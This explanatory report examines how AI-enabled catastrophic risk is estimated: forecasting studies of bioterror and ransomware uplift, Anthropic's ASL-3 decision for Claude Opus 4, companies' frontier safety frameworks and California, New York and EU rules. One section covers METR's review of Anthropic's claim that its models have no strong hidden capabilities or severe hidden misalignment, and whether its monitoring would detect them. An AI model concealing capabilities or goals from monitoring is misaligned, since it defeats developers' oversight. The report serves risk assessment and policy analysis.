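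Human experts did this only for the ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, SaferAI also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. In the ransomware scenario, Claude's estimates of the chances of success were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage were as much as 70 percent lower. Claude and the human experts therefore disagreed most about the quantities that a trial of individual performance doesn't measure.

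Claude's answers gave a yearly loss of between $9 million and $1.7 billion (a 90 percent range) with the best AI of October 2025, and between $30 million and $2.9 billion with an AI that could solve every task on the benchmarks. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The calculation assumes that criminals can get round a model's safeguards and that defenders don't respond. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

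Even so, writing the numbers down is useful because someone who thinks $102 million is too high can point to the estimate in the table that they think is wrong. For example, SaferAI tied the success of ransom negotiations to a benchmark of hacking puzzles, because neither of its two benchmarks tests negotiation. That link is obviously weak, and anyone with better evidence can replace it without redoing the rest.

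### From a laboratory result to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) starts from an imagined trial instead of a benchmark. Righetti supposes that AI enabled an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus within three months, and also helped people write workable attack plans. He then asks how much more likely a lone attacker or a group of up to five would be to cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

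Righetti multiplies six quantities: the number of people with enough education and money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also manage it in the real world, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who could make a virus in practice | 89,000 | 981,000 |
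| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90 percent range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people don't have a doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to attempt an attack than people who do. Without AI, the assumed rate is 0.3 attempts a year per million people with such a doctorate and 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates. Righetti assumes that AI doubles the second rate to 0.06. No trial could test these rates, and Righetti describes the evidence for them as low, although security agencies may have better data.

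Righetti also estimates how long attackers would keep trying. Of those willing to spend a month on the work, about 32 percent would continue for three months and 4 percent for two years. These figures draw on past terrorist plots and a survey, with a rough check against how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. If they are right, a three-month trial that keeps most of its participants will overstate how many real attackers would finish. AI that gave people early successes might also keep more of them going, and a trial could miss this effect if most of its participants would stay anyway.

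Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers, which may have influenced theirs.

### What experts expect

The largest survey on this question is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how those estimates would change under different assumptions about AI.

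| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards were a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, and measures to stop people getting around the restrictions on AI models. Experts thought the two together would bring the risk almost back to 0.3 percent. As in the opening example, this is the total risk. Checks on DNA orders would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the fair comparison is with the risk in a world that has the checks but not the AI. The table doesn't include that figure.

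The estimate was 1.5 percent when AI did well on a written test and 1.25 percent when half of non-experts could actually make a virus. The second situation is more dangerous, so the estimates are probably too rough for such a small difference to be meaningful.

The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent includes risk from later models, so it doesn't measure only the effect of the model that passes the test. The experts were forecasting for 2028 and assuming that a model had passed the test by early 2026. An expert who hears that AI reached this level early will expect AI to be better still two years later.

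Most participants expected AI to achieve the test result after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 had already achieved it by April 2025. This could mean that the danger is closer, or that the test was a less reliable sign of danger than it seemed, so it doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5 percent.

### After the laboratory trial

The institute ran another survey around Active Site's laboratory trial, in which novices with models did no better at the core tasks than novices without them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 77 people in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the result, their median estimate for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

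Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2 percent, and the estimates moved closer together. This convergence is weak evidence that they became more accurate, because participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result.

Participants also considered an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of people with models succeeded and 5 percent of people without them did. This fivefold effect raised their median estimate only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A smaller rise makes sense, because the survey also counted accidental releases, and skilled attackers don't depend on what novices can do. If a share s of the original risk came from people like those in the trial, and only that share rose fivefold, then

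1 + 4s = 0.7 / 0.3

and s is one third. The forecasters didn't necessarily reason this way, but anyone using a trial to estimate risk has to decide on a similar share, at least roughly.

### Checking a forecast of something rare

Insurers can check a forecast of house fires within a year, but a forecast of a rare catastrophe is much harder to check. Even 50 years without a catastrophe would favour a yearly chance of 0.3 percent over 1.5 percent by less than two to one, and AI would be very different by then.

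Researchers can check forecasts of nearer-term events. In the checks so far, experts underestimated how quickly models would match virologists on a test and overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Raising or lowering every estimate would not correct both errors. The 15 people in the second survey who best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for all respondents. But skill at predicting a trial may not carry over to predicting terrorism.

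Combining different kinds of evidence helps if each is used for the quantity it measures. A trial can help estimate the chance of success, crime records can help estimate the number of attempts and the damage, and benchmarks can suggest how far newer models have moved beyond those in the trial. The main danger is counting the same evidence twice. The forecasters' median of 0.2 percent already takes the Active Site result into account, so lowering it further because of that trial would count the result twice.

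### How far a trial should move an estimate

How much a trial result should change an estimate of risk depends on how much more likely the result is under one explanation than under another. For simplicity, suppose that the models in the Active Site trial either tripled novices' success rate or made no difference. The trial recorded four successes with models and five without. That result is about seven times as likely if the models made no difference, when each explanation is given the underlying success rate that fits the result best.

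Someone who had been 90 percent sure that models tripled the success rate should now be about 56 percent sure, and someone who had thought it 10 percent likely should now think it less than 2 percent likely. They still disagree, even though both have responded correctly to the same evidence. More trials would eventually bring their estimates together if the trials measured the same thing, but in practice each new trial tests newer models, which may have a different effect.

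People can also agree about the trial and disagree about what it means for risk. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent. Ana thinks 0.2 percentage points of that come from novices using AI, while Ben thinks only 0.02 do, because he worries mainly about trained scientists. If the trial persuades both of them to halve the novices' part, Ana's estimate falls to 0.2 percent and Ben's only to 0.29 percent. Ben's estimate changes less, even though he accepts the same evidence, because the trial had little to do with his reasons for worrying.

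A third person might accept the result for the models of 2025 but leave a forecast for 2028 almost unchanged, because AI will be far better by then. This is reasonable, but someone who responds to every reassuring trial this way, and treats every alarming one as confirmation, has stopped learning from trials. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down in advance how each possible result would change their estimate, as Parry and colleagues asked theirs to do. Two people who disagree can also use these notes to check, before anyone pays for a trial, whether any result would bring their estimates closer together.

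## What companies and laws accept as evidence

Before releasing a model, AI companies usually ask whether their tests rule out a stated level of danger, and add safeguards if the tests don't. They seldom estimate expected deaths. This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model without the safeguards. American state laws mainly require companies to publish how they judge catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish, and don't impose that burden of proof.

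### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic's policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic measured this help against the tools available in 2023.

Most of the company's tests could only rule the danger out, because a model that did badly on them was clearly below the threshold. The company needed harder tests, usually trials with people, to show that a model had crossed the threshold. In one such trial, the planning trial described earlier, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. The company took a ratio of 5 or more as a sign of significant additional risk and considered 2.8 or less acceptable.

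Opus 4 was therefore below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule the danger out, which was reasonable for such a small trial. If the published margins are 95 percent confidence intervals, the interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, it runs from about 1 to just over 3. A strict rule that the whole interval must lie below 2.8 would have required the protections for both models. Anthropic added them only to Opus 4, so it must have relied heavily on the other tests.

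| Test | Lines Anthropic had set | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, ratio to internet-only group | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First virus task, done by the model alone | Safe below 50%, dangerous above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second virus task, done by the model alone | Safe below 50%, dangerous above 80% | 72% | 64% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
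| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

These results are mixed. Opus 4 scored above the upper threshold on one virus task, but it did slightly worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions. The Virology Capabilities Test couldn't distinguish between the models, because Sonnet 3.7 had already scored above the virologists' average. Sonnet 4 scored between the two thresholds on both virus tasks, so Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation.

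Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also questioned the models for three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, while Sonnet 4 did not improve enough to increase harm. Both still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Turning these results into a decision takes judgement, because there is no formula for it. One internal team wrote a report on Opus 4's capabilities, another criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided. They released the model with ASL-3 protections, including stronger defences against theft of its weights and software that blocks dangerous biological information.

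Anthropic's decision to activate these protections also depended less on test results than the thresholds suggest. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to apply them to its next most advanced model, Opus 4, whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were needed and to start improving them in use. The company could remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

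Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that "we can't rule it out". He also said the safeguards targeted only the most dangerous uses, because the company did not want to hinder its customers, so a false alarm would do fairly little harm. But the policy was voluntary, and as Perrigo points out, Anthropic itself judged whether it had complied.

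### Epoch AI's critique

Three weeks later, Epoch AI questioned the upper threshold. That threshold was five times the internet-only group's score of 25 percent, or 125 percent, which was impossible to reach if scores stopped at 100 percent. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores or the marking scheme. Its alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since 25 plus 80 is 105.

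Although scores could not exceed 100 percent, the trial could still have shown that the model was above the acceptable level, because a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70 percent; people with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent.

Epoch AI also found that companies' biological evaluations generally gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop weapons. The evaluations didn't test hands-on skill and barely tested whether an attacker could get a laboratory. Secrecy about dangerous details explained some of the missing information, but it didn't explain why companies left out basic facts such as how hard testers had tried to get a model's best performance.

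Even so, it concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in adding the protections, because the evidence made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

The rule's more serious weakness is that it constrains only companies that test. A company that treats the absence of alarming results as permission to release a model can get that permission most easily by not testing. Epoch AI found ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had run any.

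### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework requires extra safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the classification a precaution. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and automatically monitoring its answers.

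A month later the company treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High on the same grounds. Precautionary classifications tend to persist, because a company that can't rule out the danger for one model will find it harder to do so for a more capable successor. A series of models can therefore carry the label without anyone having shown that the first one warranted it. This does little harm if readers remember that the label can be precautionary, but a journalist or legislator who counts High models as proven dangerous will be wrong about most of them.

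### How the companies' thresholds differ

Companies often revise these frameworks. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026, so any comparison needs dates.

| Framework | Threshold for biological weapons | What the model is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated for known weapons; AI models of 2023 for new ones |
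| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm" on a severe scale | Implied by "additional", with no date |
| Meta, February 2025 | Would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack (its highest level) | Existing tools and resources |

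Meta's highest threshold was the hardest to reach because it required a model to uniquely enable an attack. A model that made an existing kind of attack ten times easier would not meet it, though it could still count as high risk, a lower level in the same framework. Meta also compares models with existing tools, so the baseline can rise whenever anyone releases a better model.

Google DeepMind's threshold is based on harm rather than performance. Taken literally, it requires an estimate of how many people would attack and how much damage they would do, which is more evidence about the world than other companies' thresholds require. Before adopting it, Google DeepMind relied more than OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks, which test only the model. In Epoch AI's 2025 count, benchmarks made up about 80 percent of Google DeepMind's biological evaluations, compared with about 50 percent of OpenAI's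 and 40 percent of Anthropic's.

The frameworks also differed on what triggered safeguards and what let a company relax them. OpenAI ran quick tests on every model to identify those that needed closer study, and an internal safety group then advised the leadership. Before relaxing its requirements to match a less careful rival, the company had to confirm what the rival had released, announce the change and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind used early-warning tests, followed by a written argument that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Meta would hold back a high-risk model until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate, and would stop developing a model that reached the highest risk level.

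Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer relies on fixed safety levels for future models. It recommends that developers of models above the threshold make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the models. This standard covers safeguards as well as capability, so it is closer to a claim about harm than the 2025 rule was. Anthropic also plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it gave Opus 4, and does not name a test result that would let it remove them.

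The change came partly from experience with the old thresholds. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Anthropic found biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says one of the policy's failures was that it did not produce agreement on how risky models are, especially in biology. Anthropic had the same trouble with its threshold for AI that does AI research, and wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached it required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

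A strong argument is a more flexible standard than a numerical threshold, but it is harder to fail. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. It has not committed to following its own recommendations for the industry, because it does not want to stop development while less careful rivals continue.

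However, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by how little its own models add to the risk from everyone else's, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a large absolute risk even when its own share is small.

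### An outside check on a claim of low risk

A claim that a model is safe needs evidence too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It based this argument on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

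Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

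The most important doubt about a verdict of "low" risk is whether the company's methods would have detected a high risk, so the same verdict from two companies can deserve very different amounts of trust. In an invented example, a reviewer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. The company's methods give a verdict of "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low, but also 60 percent of the time when it is high. After a verdict of "low", the chance that the risk is high falls only to about 14 percent. If the methods missed a high risk just 5 percent of the time, it would fall to about 1 percent.

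Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Some examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would have supposed.

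### A threshold met by forecast

METR also examined Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such a speedup could make every other danger arrive sooner. A model meets the threshold if it can replace the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

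This rule compares the rate of progress before and after, and adds a weak test of cause. Anthropic considered relying only on a comparison with how fast progress would have been without AI, but rejected that option in July 2026. Under the rule, a model does not meet the threshold if progress stays at its old rate, even if progress would have slowed a great deal without AI. The company reasoned that such a trend might continue, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration.

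The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined measure of benchmark scores (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval includes 2, so we can't tell from this measurement alone whether the rate has doubled. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

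METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Outsiders can't easily check either judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

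Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The day before the filing, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because expectations count as evidence under the rule. A company can therefore declare a danger based on a forecast, while a court or a sceptical scientist would ask for an observation.

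### What the laws require

None of the main laws requires a company to run a trial with people.

| Law or code | Words for cause | Evidence the company must produce |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "materially contribute" | A public framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | "caused or materially enabled" | A safety protocol and records of tests |
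| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Close to California's |
| EU code of practice | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" | Up-to-date evaluations, a risk estimate and a report to regulators |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to catastrophic harm, on the scale described earlier, from a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A model can contribute materially without being the only cause.

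The law never uses the word "uplift", but it does compare a model with other sources. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that its model adds nothing to what a textbook or website provides, but it can't use a rival's chatbot to make that argument. This prevents the baseline from rising with each new model. The exclusion covers only information, so it gives a developer little protection if the model coaches someone through an experiment.

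Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They choose the tests themselves, and benchmark scores alone could be enough to meet these requirements.

The state's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for a violation, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own framework. The state has to prove the violation, but not that the model raised any risk. This makes cases easier to prove, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little.

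A company's legally binding promises may also differ from its better-known ones. According to its policy, Anthropic addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticizes Anthropic's compliance framework as weaker than its main policy and as lacking binding provisions on models used inside the company.

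New York's legislature first passed a more demanding bill, in June 2025, that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's conduct had to be a "substantial factor" in it, a test similar to the one California's courts use. To enforce the ban, a regulator would have had to show how dangerous a model was, not just that a company had ignored its own rules.

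Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the ban and relies on published frameworks and incident reports. A federal law could still override both states' rules. According to Mowshowitz, a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 would have overridden much of state law.

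### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the code's test is whether a model significantly lowers barriers for attackers or significantly increases the harm they could do. A claim that a model lowers barriers is close to a claim about uplift, but the code doesn't specify a date or a set of tools for the comparison. Companies must use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art. The code's examples include human uplift studies, question sets, red teaming and simulations, so a company can comply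 without a comparison group.

Developers must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or words. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk in advance, with a margin for error, and may go ahead only if the model meets them. They usually need independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The developer therefore has to justify a release to the regulator, whereas in California the state has to show that the developer did something wrong.

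The code requires much less certainty about cause after a serious incident has occurred. Developers must report deaths and other serious incidents to which their model "directly or indirectly" led, even if they only suspect a causal link with reasonable likelihood. For a death, the first report is due within ten days of learning that the model was involved. A company could therefore have to report a user's suicide years before a court decides whether its chatbot helped cause it.
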